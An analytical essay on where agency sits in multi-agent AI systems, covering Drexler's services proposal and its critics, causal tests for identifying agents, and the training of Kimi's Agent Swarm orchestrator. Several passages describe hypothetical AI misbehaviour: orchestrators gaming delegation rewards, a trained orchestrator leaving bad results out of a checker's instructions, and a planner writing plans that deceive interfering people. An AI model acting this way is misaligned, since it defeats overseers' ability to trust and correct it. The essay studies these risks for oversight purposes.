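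Suppose an orchestrator replaces the votes with three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third. It weights effectiveness at 50%, safety at 30% and cost at 20%. A scores 2.2, B 2.1 and C 1.7, so the system now has a single consistent ranking. The services have not changed, so whether the whole system behaves like one maximiser depends on how the coordination layer combines their results.

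This fits Drexler's conclusion, which is only that a system of services need not be a single maximiser. He accepted that people could deliberately combine services into an agent, and that coupled services might unintentionally come to behave like one. He wrote that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. He also conceded that advanced services could help people build dangerous agents, give more power to people who want to do harm, and supply products that harm the people who enjoy them.

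### Whether users and markets will demand agents

Drexler used medical research to test his proposal. Other researchers had warned that a superintelligence told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. He replied that nobody needs to assign such a broad task to one system. Medical research consists of many jobs, from modelling cells to allocating money, and the law already requires human oversight of much of it. A drug-development programme might therefore use separate services to design molecules, predict side effects and plan trials, with an orchestrator directing all three.

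Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that AI tools that leave action to people will not last. A tool and an agent can both calculate the best action, but the tool shows it to a person, while the agent carries it out. Gwern's economic argument is that people want results more than advice, and that human approval slows the system down. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading system, no improvement to the software can make the system more than twice as fast.

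The second premise is weaker for drugs than for trading. Suppose human reviews take up six months of a ten-year drug programme. Removing them would save only 5% of the time. But if better AI cut everything else to two years, the reviews would take up a fifth of the total, so the pressure to remove people is small at first and grows as the rest of the programme speeds up.

Gwern also argues that agents learn better because they can choose their own data. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, first learned from human games and became superhuman only after playing against itself and exploring positions that people had never tried. Likewise, a drug-discovery service that chooses which molecule to test next should learn more than one with a fixed set of past results. But a company can give it that choice within a budget and a list of permitted compounds. To show that the programme as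 a whole would become an agent, Gwern needs the further premise that companies will hand over the overall decisions as well as the laboratory ones.

Drexler doubted that people would hand strategic decisions to AI. He argued that speed matters in trading and missile defence, but strategic decisions leave time for thought, and an AI that can make excellent decisions can equally well offer people excellent options. The AI researcher Richard Ngo disagreed. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), he argued that a company has no reason to keep a chief executive who can no longer improve on an AI's strategy. The company might then merge its narrow systems into a single system and tell it to "maximise shareholder value". According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

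Developers have since moved part of the way toward what Gwern predicted. Claude Code, for example, can launch workflows without an approval prompt. But only a minority of the projects Wei examined rely on a single agent. So far, demand for autonomy has not led developers to stop dividing systems into parts.

### Whether the integrator must hold the goal

Ngo's more technical objection is that many complex tasks do not divide cleanly. His example is writing the critique itself, which required him to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and update it as he wrote. He could not see how separate services would share that work. In the drug programme, a sign of liver damage in an animal test could change the dose, the choice of patients and whether to continue at all.

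Drug companies nevertheless divide this work between departments and use meetings to handle the connections. So showing that parts of a task affect one another is not enough to support the objection. Ngo's stronger premise is that systems will perform worse if people have to specify, or even understand, what each module does and how it communicates. He noted that learned structures had already outperformed human-designed ones on simpler tasks. Shah also expected structured systems to come first and more integrated ones to replace them as data and computing power grew. If they are right, competition will make the components' roles and messages harder to read, even if it does not remove them.

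Another objection concerns the orchestrator directly. In the drug programme, it runs as follows:

1. The programme requires trade-offs between services, such as accepting a weaker drug to avoid a side effect.
2. Something has to make those trade-offs.
3. To make them well, it needs a measure of overall success and the ability to predict how each service will affect it.
4. Anything that has both, and can direct the services, is an agent pursuing overall success.

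Ngo makes a more cautious version of this argument. An overseer service that combines modules for any task would need to understand the world broadly and to carry out and monitor long plans. If it had a goal of its own, it could use the modules to reach that goal.

The first three premises are plausible, though people or written rules could make some of the trade-offs. The argument depends most on the fourth, and whether it is true depends on the orchestrator. A planning program might score ten plans against a given measure of success and stop. Nothing makes it pursue success after that. Suppose instead that a company trains an orchestrator for years on whether its drugs win approval. Training will strengthen any habit that leads to approval, possibly including leaving bad results out of the instructions to a checker. That orchestrator is a much better candidate for an agent. Both systems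 could have the same diagram, so an overseer of a trained orchestrator, such as the one in Kimi's Agent Swarm, would need to know what the training rewarded. The overseer could also use a formal test of whether the orchestrator's behaviour adapts when the consequences of its actions change.

The computer engineer Wei Dai raised a different problem in a comment on Shah's summary, which is that limits on a planning service do not limit the plans it writes. Wei Dai asked why a planner with a fixed amount of time and computing power could not produce a plan to cure cancer that involved deceiving anyone who might interfere, or even human extinction. Someone could then connect the planner to a program that executes plans, and connect that program to the internet.

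Shah replied that the dangerous subgoals would be "one level up", in the plan rather than the service, where people could find them more easily. He also argued that the combined system would have no long-term goal of its own, because its aim would depend on each request, though he agreed that this does not clearly solve any major problem. Peter McCluskey, another commenter, thought that Drexler would reject "cure cancer" as too broad and have people divide it into narrower tasks. After rereading the proposal, he concluded that senior decision-makers would probably have access to broader planning services and restrict who else could use them.

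Both replies depend on people reading plans or controlling access, and neither shows that an agent is hard to assemble. Wei Dai was largely right that assembling one is easy, since the simple tool-calling loop behind many current agents is close to a planner connected to an executor.

### What large language models changed

In 2019, Drexler expected efficiency to keep services narrow. Optimising a system for one task tends to remove abilities that the task does not need, just as a race car cannot carry a busload of passengers. An efficient translation system would never plan a route for a vehicle, so its label would describe fairly well what it could do.

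Large language models weakened that guarantee. *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years* (2023) reports Drexler's judgement that his abstract model still fitted reality quite well, although the technology was very different from anything he had anticipated. He had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, but one general model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions, and developers could adapt it for a particular role with further training or a prompt.

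A component with a narrow job can therefore have broad abilities. The summariser in the rent example could probably also write a business plan or a computer virus. An overseer can no longer tell from a component's name what it can't do, and has to rely on instructions, restricted access and the trace.

Drexler conceded that language models had significantly, though not decisively, weakened his argument that general agents would be more complex to build than services. General agents now seemed easier to reach, and he considered their development likely. He still held that a collection of services is not equivalent to a single maximiser, but he called the news from language models "far from reassuring", because a model that can imitate many kinds of people can also act out the worst kinds of agent.

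### Separating proposals, criticism and action

Drexler later developed a version of his proposal for systems built from general models. In this version, which he calls the open agency model, some models propose plans, others criticise them and others carry out the chosen steps. People set the aims and direct the process. He considers a single agent suitable for driving a car, but lists drug development among the tasks that suit an open agency.

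In the drug programme, the company's leaders would state an aim, a budget and a deadline. Several models would each write a plan, and other models would look for flaws in the plans. People would choose a plan using those criticisms. Separate agents would carry out its first step, and monitoring systems would compare the results with the plan before anyone approved the next step.

This answers part of Wei Dai's objection, because a disastrous plan would have to pass through critics and people before anything acted on it. Other components would also have to be able to use the plan, which makes it more readable than one hidden inside a single model. Drexler treats a poorly explained plan as a good candidate for rejection. But a clear explanation can still be incomplete, as when the footnote was innocently dropped in the rent example. Gwern warns that a summary may leave out the drawback that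 matters most to people, and that people check less carefully as they come to trust a system.

Drexler states that the model describes roles, not the systems that fill them, and that one large model could fill every role. If it did, a critic might share the planner's blind spots, and the checks would be less independent than they appear on the diagram. In his 2023 reassessment, Drexler recommends making collusion difficult by using diverse models that compete with one another and critics with no memory of earlier exchanges, though developers may not pay for that diversity.

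The proposal relies on the idea that agency can be split into parts. An agent needs a goal, a picture of its situation, the ability to plan and the means to act, and a different system can supply each one. In the drug programme, the leaders set the goal, laboratory data describe the situation, planning models make the plans, and contractors and robots carry them out. The whole still acts like an agent, much as a company does. The separation helps an overseer because the goal is written down in a known place, where someone can read and change it.

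That advantage disappears if another part has acquired a goal of its own. Nobody has established whether developers can train a very capable general planner without also giving it some tendency to favour certain outcomes. Separation also doesn't guarantee that people can redirect the whole system. A reader commenting on *The Open Agency Model* points out that well-meaning people can form a badly behaved corporation, and that the goals of corporations and ant colonies can be very hard to change. The commenter advises checking whether people can redirect particular designs instead of assuming that they can redirect every open agency.

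### Splitting the coordinator

If a goal is most likely to form in the orchestrator, an obvious response is to divide the orchestrator too. Ngo expected Drexler to say that the overseer service would itself consist of limited services. The dispute would then be about how well such an overseer could compete with an undivided one.

In the drug programme, for example, a statistical model could rank compounds, a fixed rule could set the budget for each trial, a table could assign jobs to laboratories, and a preset limit on side effects could halt a trial. None of these parts needs information about the whole programme, and engineers could test each one separately.

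The difficulty returns when the parts conflict. Suppose the ranking puts compound A first, but the budget rule excludes its trial. A script could always choose the next compound that the company can afford. Anyone could read that script, but it would make the same choice even if a rival's trial had just shown that the cheaper compound was useless. A capable model could take that result into account, but it would need information about the ranking, the budget, the alternatives and the programme's aim, which would make it the coordinator again, one level up.

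Splitting the coordinator can still reduce the problem. If simple rules settle 980 of every 1,000 decisions, people may have time to settle the other 20 themselves. If 600 of the decisions depend on the state of the whole programme, they probably won't, and the company will be tempted to hand those decisions to a model. Splitting works to the extent that coordination is itself nearly decomposable. Otherwise, whatever resolves the conflicts ends up making the judgement about the whole.

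Limiting the information each part receives makes it harder for any one part to manipulate the whole system, but it can also prevent a part from detecting an error, as happened in the rent example, where the checker never received the housing report. Giving a checker more information would make it more effective, but would also bring it closer to having a view of the whole system.

Even a coordinator made entirely of readable rules can serve a goal that appears in none of them. If a company repeatedly adjusts its rules and keeps whichever version gets the most drugs approved, the rules will come to favour approval, perhaps by requiring less thorough checks for side effects. Drexler similarly argues that a system of services could still develop drives such as acquiring resources through evolutionary pressure, even if every service has a limited goal.

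Gwern suggests that Google Maps may already have become, in effect, an agent with a hidden reward. Its designers built a tool that recommends routes, but drivers follow the recommendations, which changes the traffic, and their phones send back data on the results. Gwern assumes that Google also tests changes to the service and keeps those that increase its use. An overseer who wanted to identify the hidden reward would have to examine how the company chooses between versions, because the route-finding software might contain no trace of it.

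## A causal test for which part of a system is the agent

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy, meaning its rule for picking actions, if its actions affected the world in a different way. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent because it would charge a different amount if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to fit a pipe exactly stops the water as well as any plug, but it is not an agent because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider. The same test can distinguish between parts of a system. If Google stopped gaining from heavier use of Maps, the route-finding software would go on recommending the same routes, while the people who choose between its versions would presumably start choosing differently.

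The definition concerns what a system would do under other conditions, so a trace of what it actually did is not enough to apply the definition. That requires experiments, and most of *Discovering Agents* is about which ones.

### A mouse, some ice and some cheese

A causal graph joins variables with arrows. An arrow runs from one variable to another if changing the first, with everything else held fixed, changes the second. In Kenton and colleagues' smallest example, a mouse in the middle of three icy squares steps left or right. It lands where it meant to with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. Arrows run from the mouse's choice to its position and from its position to whether it gets the cheese.

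Going right wins the cheese with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), which is 0.7, so the mouse goes right. But a leaf that always blew to the right would produce the same graph. To distinguish them, Kenton and colleagues give every variable a mechanism variable, which represents how that variable behaves. Here the mechanism variables are the mouse's rule for choosing, the slipperiness p, and the probability q that the cheese is on the right. If the cheese is usually on the left instead (q = 0.1), and the mouse has enough trials to find out, going right would win only 30% of the time. The mouse therefore changes its rule, and the graph gains an arrow from the cheese's mechanism to the mouse's, which the leaf's graph would not. The change has to last because a mouse with a settled habit cannot respond to cheese that moves once without warning.

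The mouse also adapts to the ice. If p falls to 0.25, it does best by aiming left and slipping right. If an experimenter makes the cheese arrive at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, which shows that it cares about its position only as a way to get the cheese.

The full procedure has four steps:

1. Choose the variables, and find a way to measure and change each one and its mechanism.
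2. Hold everything fixed except two variables, change one, and draw an arrow if the other responds. Repeat for every pair, in both directions.
3. For each arrow between mechanisms, make two cuts. Remove the downstream effects of the variable that may be the goal, and check that the rule still responds to changes in it. Then remove the effects of the decision itself, and check that the response disappears.
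4. Where an arrow passes both checks, label one variable a decision and the other its goal. Decisions and goals joined by such arrows belong to one agent.

Kenton and colleagues prove that this test recovers the true structure under certain assumptions. The most demanding is that every agent responds optimally to every change, which language models don't do. If a model fails to adapt, the outcome may be irrelevant to its goals, or it may have failed to detect the change. Simulations in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) offer some reassurance about imperfect agents. The researchers changed the conditions of simple decision problems and used the way the policy adapted to reconstruct the problems' hidden causal structure. They did this with high accuracy, even when they let the agents make fairly serious mistakes. But the problems had only a few yes-or-no variables, and the researchers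 already knew who was making the decisions.

### The research assistant under two changes

An overseer who wants to locate the agent in the rent example could make two changes. The first alters what counts as success by having raters who used to prefer firm answers prefer ones that mention changes of definition. The second alters the effect of the summariser's output by having a program cut every summary to its first 20 words before passing it on.

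After either change, the summariser may write something different because it has received a different instruction, even though it still follows the same rule. To test whether the rule has changed, the overseer has to give the same document and instruction to the summariser from before the change and the one from after it, and compare the results over several tries. The table shows the outcome for three invented versions of the assistant.

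| Part | Developers train only the orchestrator on ratings | Developers train the orchestrator and summariser on ratings | Developers train nothing, but edit prompts after reading the ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Adapts to both changes | Adapts to both changes | No change of its own |
| Summariser | No change | Adapts to both changes | No change of its own |
| Search tool, code runner, checker | No change | No change | No change |
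| Developers | No change | No change | Adapt to both changes |

When only the orchestrator learns, it starts requesting "figures and any notes on definitions" under the new ratings, and one figure at a time under the 20-word limit.

If the summariser also learns, it may start keeping footnotes even when told "figures only", so the orchestrator no longer needs to change. An overseer who let both learn at once might see one adapt and wrongly conclude that the other is not an agent. The procedure therefore holds every other rule fixed while it tests one.

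The last column is the easiest to misread. The orchestrator's instructions change there too, and the traces from before and after could exactly match those in the first column. The difference appears only if someone stops the developers from editing the prompts, in which case the instructions in the last column stay the same whatever users prefer.

Running the whole procedure would take a lot of computation. Five parts and a rating make six variables, or 12 with their mechanisms, which gives 132 ordered pairs to test under various settings of the other variables. Where a part learns by training, many of those tests need a new training run. An overseer with a specific suspicion can run far fewer tests, since applying the two changes to each of the five parts takes ten comparisons.

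### Adapting within a run and between runs

If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat behaves as before, so by Kenton and colleagues' definition it is not an agent. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the change, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning, in which training strengthens actions that lead to reward. The training process adapts to new conditions, but the policy generally does not once it is frozen.

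A language model blurs this distinction because it can respond to what it reads without changing its parameters. Suppose the 20-word limit takes effect overnight. A frozen orchestrator receives a summary that contains the rents but not the wages, so it asks for the wages separately. It has adapted within the run, and the trace has an extra row as a result. It could not adapt to the new ratings in this way because it receives no ratings during the run.

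The test therefore identifies different agents at different timescales. During a run, the orchestrator is an agent that tries to complete the answer. Over months, the training process is an agent that tries to raise ratings, and it has shaped the orchestrator's habits. An overseer can investigate the orchestrator's run-time goal in minutes by tampering with a tool and reading the new traces. Identifying the training process's goal requires retraining, or at least records of earlier training runs under different rewards.

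### A goal that neither part has

Suppose the orchestrator drafts several plans and picks the one that gets the highest score from a separate model, the scorer. The developers train the scorer to predict user ratings accurately. Engineers call this arrangement actor-critic, and Kenton and colleagues use it as one of their examples.

Applied to the separate parts, the procedure finds two agents. The orchestrator's goal is a high score, so it does not change its behaviour if users' tastes change but the scorer stays the same. The scorer's goal is to minimise (R − Y)², where R is the actual rating and Y its prediction. Neither aims to raise ratings, so an overseer who examined them one by one would find nothing wrong with either. But if the overseer treats the pair as a single variable, the procedure finds one agent that adapts its behaviour to get higher ratings, and would influence the users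 to get them if that worked. Kenton and colleagues accept both graphs as accurate descriptions at different levels of detail. The coarser graph is arguably more informative for oversight, because the goal that matters, raising ratings, appears only there.

The procedure can also merge distinct agents. Kenton and colleagues discuss a person and a robot helper that both pursue the person's goals, and their method labels the two as one agent. It would also merge an orchestrator and a summariser trained on the same ratings. Whether such a pair works as a unit depends partly on synergy, the information that parts carry only in combination, which the causal test does not measure.

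### How well a goal predicts behaviour

The causal test says whether a part adapts, not how strongly it pursues a goal. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a score based on prediction. If assuming that a system wants something makes its actions much easier to predict, the system is strongly directed at that goal. For every level of success that is possible, they take the policy that achieves exactly that level and is otherwise as random as it can be. This gives a family of policies that assume nothing except the goal. The score uses whichever member of the family best predicts the system:

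MEG(π, U) = max over π′ of E[log π′(d | c) − log(1/n)]

Here π is the system's policy, U is the proposed goal and π′ is a member of the family. The system picks action d from n options after seeing information c, and E is the average over what it actually does. A score of zero means the goal predicts the system's actions no better than guessing at random. With two options and logarithms to base 2, the highest score for one decision is 1.

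Suppose an orchestrator can request "figures only" or "figures and notes", and half the documents contain an important footnote. If its goal were accuracy, it would request notes for those documents and only figures for the rest. If its goal were to give firm answers or save money, it would always request only figures.

| What the orchestrator does | Score for accuracy | Score for firm answers | Score for saving money |
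|---|---|---|---|
| Always asks for figures only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Suits the request to the document 90% of the time | 0.53 | 0 | 0 |

The score distinguishes a careful orchestrator from a careless one, but it cannot distinguish the two motives for carelessness, since both lead to the same request for every document. An overseer would have to make the motives lead to different requests, for instance by removing the penalty for longer messages. The family also includes policies that achieve very little, so an orchestrator that reliably made the wrong request would score 1 for accuracy. A high score therefore shows that behaviour is organised around a goal, but not that the behaviour advances that goal.

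*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) instead measured how fully a model uses its abilities toward a goal it has been given. The researchers estimated each model's abilities from subtasks, then compared them with its performance on the full task. Most models fell short of what their abilities allowed, and motivating prompts helped only moderately. Newer models may do better. Even so, the finding is a reason not to infer too much from a model's failure to adapt, because the model may have both the goal and the ability but not fully use that ability.

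### Where the observer draws the line

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their labels depend on which variables the causal graph includes. If an overseer leaves out user ratings, the firm tone of the answers will look like the goal. If the overseer leaves out the developers who edit the prompts, the orchestrator will look like the agent.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that every measurement of agency depends on a frame of reference that the observer has to choose. They argue this for each of the properties that other theorists consider essential, such as a boundary around the agent and a goal of its own. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about goals. For the research assistant, a user who sees only a text box might treat the entire system as the agent, a developer might pick out the orchestrator,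 and a regulator might pick out the company that retrains it. Abel and colleagues' view does not single out any of these frames as the true one.

The question can still be meaningful, because once the overseer has drawn a boundary, experiments can test whether the system inside it adapts. Which boundary is useful also depends on what the overseer can change. Someone who can only halt a run needs to know what adapts during that run, while someone who can change the ratings used in training needs to include training within the boundary.

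The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue instead in *Group Agency* (2011) that an organised group can be an agent with attitudes of its own, which its members may not share. Suppose the assistant has three checkers instead of one, and each would send only answers that meet three conditions.

| | Figures correct? | Definitions match? | Sources reliable? | Send the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
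| Checker 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Checker 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Checker 3 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority on each condition | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If the orchestrator takes a majority vote on each condition and then applies the rule, it sends an answer that every checker would have held back. The checkers' logs contain no decision to send it, because the coordination layer makes that decision by combining their judgements.

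List and Pettit would treat the organised group, including its rule for combining judgements, as the agent, provided that the group keeps its judgements consistent and acts on them. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, also allow that a group of agents can itself be an agent. They describe agency as a profile of seven capacities, including planning, learning and autonomy, each of which can be present to a greater or lesser degree. The three checkers and their voting rule would have little agency on this account, with some capacity to decide and none to learn. Under Kenton and colleagues' test, the system would contain no agent if the checkers and the rule were all fixed, because penalising wrong answers more heavily would not change its behaviour.

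### Goals stored as text

An overseer might hope to avoid all this by reading the goal, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini make the case for doing so in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*. A language agent, in their sense, is a program that calls a language model repeatedly for different mental tasks and keeps its goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary text. They argue that people can therefore predict its behaviour from its goals and beliefs, much as they predict one another's. In their view, language agents help to solve three alignment problems: uninterpretability, rewards that fail to capture what designers want, and goals that carry over wrongly from training to new situations.

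One objection to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument is that a written goal need not be the one that drives behaviour. A designer could build an agent that does the opposite of each stored instruction. Their argument still holds in that case, since anyone who knew the design could translate the text. A trained orchestrator is a harder case, because its prompt might read "give accurate answers" while years of training on ratings have taught it to avoid footnotes, and knowing the program's layout would not reveal the discrepancy.

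The causal test turns this into two experiments. First, the overseer can edit the written goal, leave the parameters alone, and see whether the orchestrator's requests change. Then the overseer can restore the original text, retrain on different ratings, and see whether the requests change again. Reading the text is a good way to learn the goal if only the text edit changes the requests, but not if the requests follow the ratings while the text stays the same. In most deployed systems, the text and the ratings probably both matter, which would make the stored text useful but incomplete evidence of the goal.

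### Who guided 950 agents

In September 2026, a dispute broke out over a real case of this kind. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that its Claude agents had found an unusual pattern of repeated DNA beside an enzyme, similar to the repeats that led scientists to the gene-editing tool CRISPR. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, the system had 950 agents and worked for 21 hours. Anthropic wrote that Claude made the discovery autonomously, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The same announcement described a way of working in which "agents collaborate with humans in every step of the process".

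Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputed the claim. He said the finding matched work the Copenhagen team had been sharing with Claude (The Irish Times, *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026). Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists could not read them. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that Anthropic had understated how much people had guided the search (Hunt, *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 2026).

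Parts of the work are easy to assign to either the humans or the AI agents. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues write in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that they chose to search reverse transcriptases, the family of enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The agents surveyed these enzymes across 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins. According to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026), the agents identified 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed them to 20. Human scientists ran the laboratory experiments. Yoon and colleagues also cite session transcripts in which Claude examined the DNA directly and recognised the repeats as atypical.

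The transcripts are good evidence of who noticed the repeats, but weaker evidence of why the agents were looking there, since a prompt can steer a search without mentioning its result. To learn more about why, Anthropic could rerun the search with instructions that name only the enzyme family and see how often the agents still flag the pattern. It could also plant a different anomaly in the database, one that no biologist had thought of, and see whether the agents flag it. To test Mestre's first worry, it could use a model whose training ended before the Copenhagen team's conversations began. None of these reruns would require retraining the agents, so each would take about a day.

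Some critics objected to the word "discovery". *Media Monitor* relays a complaint that AI companies present their systems as discoverers when they are tools, like microscopes. By Kenton and colleagues' definition, this comparison probably understates the systems' agency. A microscope does not look elsewhere when biologists become interested in something new, but Claude agents presumably would if they were given a different description of what counts as a find. They would still be adapting to a goal that people had written for them. Chai and Railton consider this typical of current AI agents, which mostly form their own subgoals and plans to serve ends that people specify. On the available evidence, both the scientists and the agents in the Anthropic search seem to adapt, the scientists in choosing what to look for and the agents in choosing where to look.

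## Kimi's Agent Swarm, where only the orchestrator is trained

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, describes a multi-agent system called Agent Swarm in its technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026). An orchestrator creates subagents during a run and divides a task among them. Moonshot decided in advance to train only the orchestrator, using reinforcement learning. The subagents run on copies of the model saved partway through its training, and their parameters stay fixed. The causal test would therefore identify the orchestrator and its training process as the agent.

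### How the swarm divides a task

The orchestrator can search the web, browse pages and run code. It also has one tool that creates a subagent from a name and a written description of its role, and another that sends that subagent a task. Many subagents can work at once. Each returns a single message when it finishes, while its searches and intermediate reasoning stay in its own working memory.

The orchestrator might handle a request to compare rents and wages in 30 cities by creating one subagent per city, by creating one for rents and another for wages, or by doing everything itself. Moonshot doesn't prescribe which. It trained the orchestrator on tasks that a single agent would struggle to complete within its step limit, such as wide searches and the analysis of long documents, but the training prompts never included instructions to divide the tasks.

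During training, a subagent's message counts as part of the orchestrator's environment, much as a web page does. Moonshot gives two reasons for this. The first is that credit is hard to assign, because subagents can do well when the final answer is wrong and badly when it is right. The answer is therefore a poor guide to which subagent's habits to strengthen. The second is that training would be unstable, because an orchestrator that learned alongside its subagents would have to keep adjusting to their changing behaviour.

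Moonshot AI's help page *Agent Swarm* describes the design as "Freeze the Players, Train Only the Coach" and credits it with "clear accountability". That is fair for learning, since any improvement during this training has to come from the orchestrator, but less fair for failed runs. A frozen subagent can still misread a table, and the orchestrator can still give it a bad instruction, so freezing the subagents would not have settled what was to blame in the rent example.

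### Paying the orchestrator to delegate

The reward for a run has three terms:

r = r_perf + λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish

The first term, r_perf, measures the success and quality of the final answer. The second rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents, and the third rewards it for subtasks that the subagents complete. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the last two terms count.

The second term guards against what Moonshot calls serial collapse, in which the orchestrator falls back on working alone. Early in training it divides tasks badly, so it gets better results by itself and may never practise enough to improve. Rewarding it for creating subagents encourages that practice but can also lead to "spurious parallelism", in which it creates many subagents without really dividing the work. The third term is meant to prevent this form of reward hacking, in which a system raises its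 measured reward without achieving what the reward is supposed to track.

The following invented figures show how the terms interact. Both weights start at 0.3.

| What the orchestrator does | Success | Subagents created | Subtasks finished | Reward at the start | Reward once the weights are zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Divides the work clumsily | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
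| Divides the work well | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Works alone and hands out pointless tasks that nobody finishes | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Works alone and hands out pointless tasks that are easy to finish | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

At the start, dividing work clumsily gets a higher reward than working alone, so the orchestrator keeps practising division. The third term also makes the reward for clumsy division higher than the reward for creating pointless tasks that are never finished. But pointless tasks that are easy to finish still get 1.2. Moonshot gradually reduces both weights to zero, after which those tasks add nothing to the reward and only the final result counts. If the orchestrator has learned to divide work well by then, doing so still raises its reward by improving that result.

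In the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, Zhang (2026) warns that an orchestrator can stop creating subagents as the extra rewards fade, and notes that Moonshot has not published its schedule for reducing them. Zhang describes the second reward term as a reward for genuine speed-ups, but Moonshot calls it an "instantiation reward", meaning a reward for creating subagents. Moonshot's label better fits its account of spurious parallelism, because rewarding only genuine speed-ups would give the orchestrator little reason to create pointless subagents.

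### A failure that no single log shows

Suppose the orchestrator in the rent example creates four subagents. It asks the first for the average rent in 2015, the second for the typical rent that tenants paid that year, and the other two for the same figure in different words. Each subagent's log shows a sensible task, a competent search and a correct answer. A reader would notice the duplication only by comparing the four assignments.

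Other cases are harder to spot, such as when the four subagents receive different questions but the orchestrator ignores three of the replies. The assignments look like a proper division of labour, so the overseer would have to compare the replies with the final answer, or rerun the task without those three subagents and see whether the answer gets worse. Inspecting each subagent would not help, because they all did their jobs. The fault is in how the orchestrator divided the task, and a badly designed reward can train it to keep dividing tasks this way.

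### Counting the slowest branch

Moonshot also limits the length of runs in a way that makes false parallelism less useful. It divides a run into stages. In each stage the orchestrator acts, usually for one step, and may set a group of subagents to work in parallel. The cost of the run is the number of critical steps:

critical steps = sum over all stages of (orchestrator's steps + steps of the slowest subagent)

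If the orchestrator takes one step and three subagents take 10, 12 and 30, the stage counts as 1 + 30 = 31 steps. If the orchestrator divides the same 52 steps of subagent work more evenly, into 18, 17 and 17, the stage counts as 1 + 18 = 19. Extra subagents therefore help only if they shorten the longest branch.

A fourth subagent that spends five steps on a pointless task leaves the number of critical steps at 19. The measure removes one reason to create pointless subagents but does not penalise them, so an overseer cannot treat a low count as proof that every subagent was useful.

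The measure could also encourage careless work. The orchestrator can save critical steps by giving the slowest subagent less to do. If that subagent needs three extra steps to read a report's footnotes, an instruction to return "figures only" would save those steps. The reward still counts success, so the orchestrator should learn to include the footnotes if whoever scores the answers notices the errors that come from skipping them. Otherwise, it would have a reason to leave them out. This is an inference from the reward, but it shows how a seemingly harmless limit on time could produce the instruction that caused the failure in the rent example.

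### Speed, accuracy and scale

Moonshot tested the swarm on WideSearch, a benchmark for collecting many facts from the web. The swarm reached target scores 3 to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent, and the speedup was largest for the highest target. Its best score was 79.0%, compared with 72.7% for the single agent.

On BrowseComp, which tests multi-step research, the swarm scored 78.4% and a single agent 60.6%. Much of that difference seems to come from memory limits. When Moonshot let the single agent discard its history whenever it ran out of room, its score rose to 74.9%, which closed 14.3 of the 17.8 points. The swarm avoids running out of room by spreading the material across its subagents' separate memories. So the swarm clearly saves time, but its extra accuracy is weaker evidence that the orchestrator has learned to divide problems well.

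*SwarmBench* (2026) compared different models as orchestrators. Kimi K2.5 kept the most subagents running at once, but it saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. *SwarmBench* concludes that a good orchestrator has to avoid needless waiting and repeated work as well as start many subagents. Some false parallelism may have survived K2.5's training, although useful subtasks of very uneven length would produce the same pattern.

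According to Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K2.5*, the swarm could use up to 100 subagents and 1,500 coordinated steps. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6*, published in April 2026, reports higher limits of 300 subagents and 4,000 steps. The new swarm scored 86.3% on BrowseComp.

### One place to watch

This design is attractive to an overseer because all learning about how to pursue a task as a team takes place in the orchestrator, which assigns roles and tasks in plain language. The orchestrator may also make few of these decisions. Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* describes a main agent that oversees 15 steps while up to 300 subagents carry out as many as 4,000. An overseer could read those 15 steps, less than 0.4% of the total, and see every assignment.

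Freezing the subagents also keeps their test results valid for longer. Developers who have tested a frozen subagent on a thousand documents do not have to repeat the tests each time the orchestrator improves, except where the orchestrator has started writing unfamiliar instructions.

That benefit may not last beyond training. Moonshot released a single set of parameters for K2.5, and the *Kimi K2.5* report describes the subagents in its tests as "K2.5-based". If the orchestrator and subagents both run on the released model, the subagents now have the parameters that the orchestrator's training changed, not the fixed ones they had during training. Tests of the earlier subagents would then be a poor guide to the ones people use.

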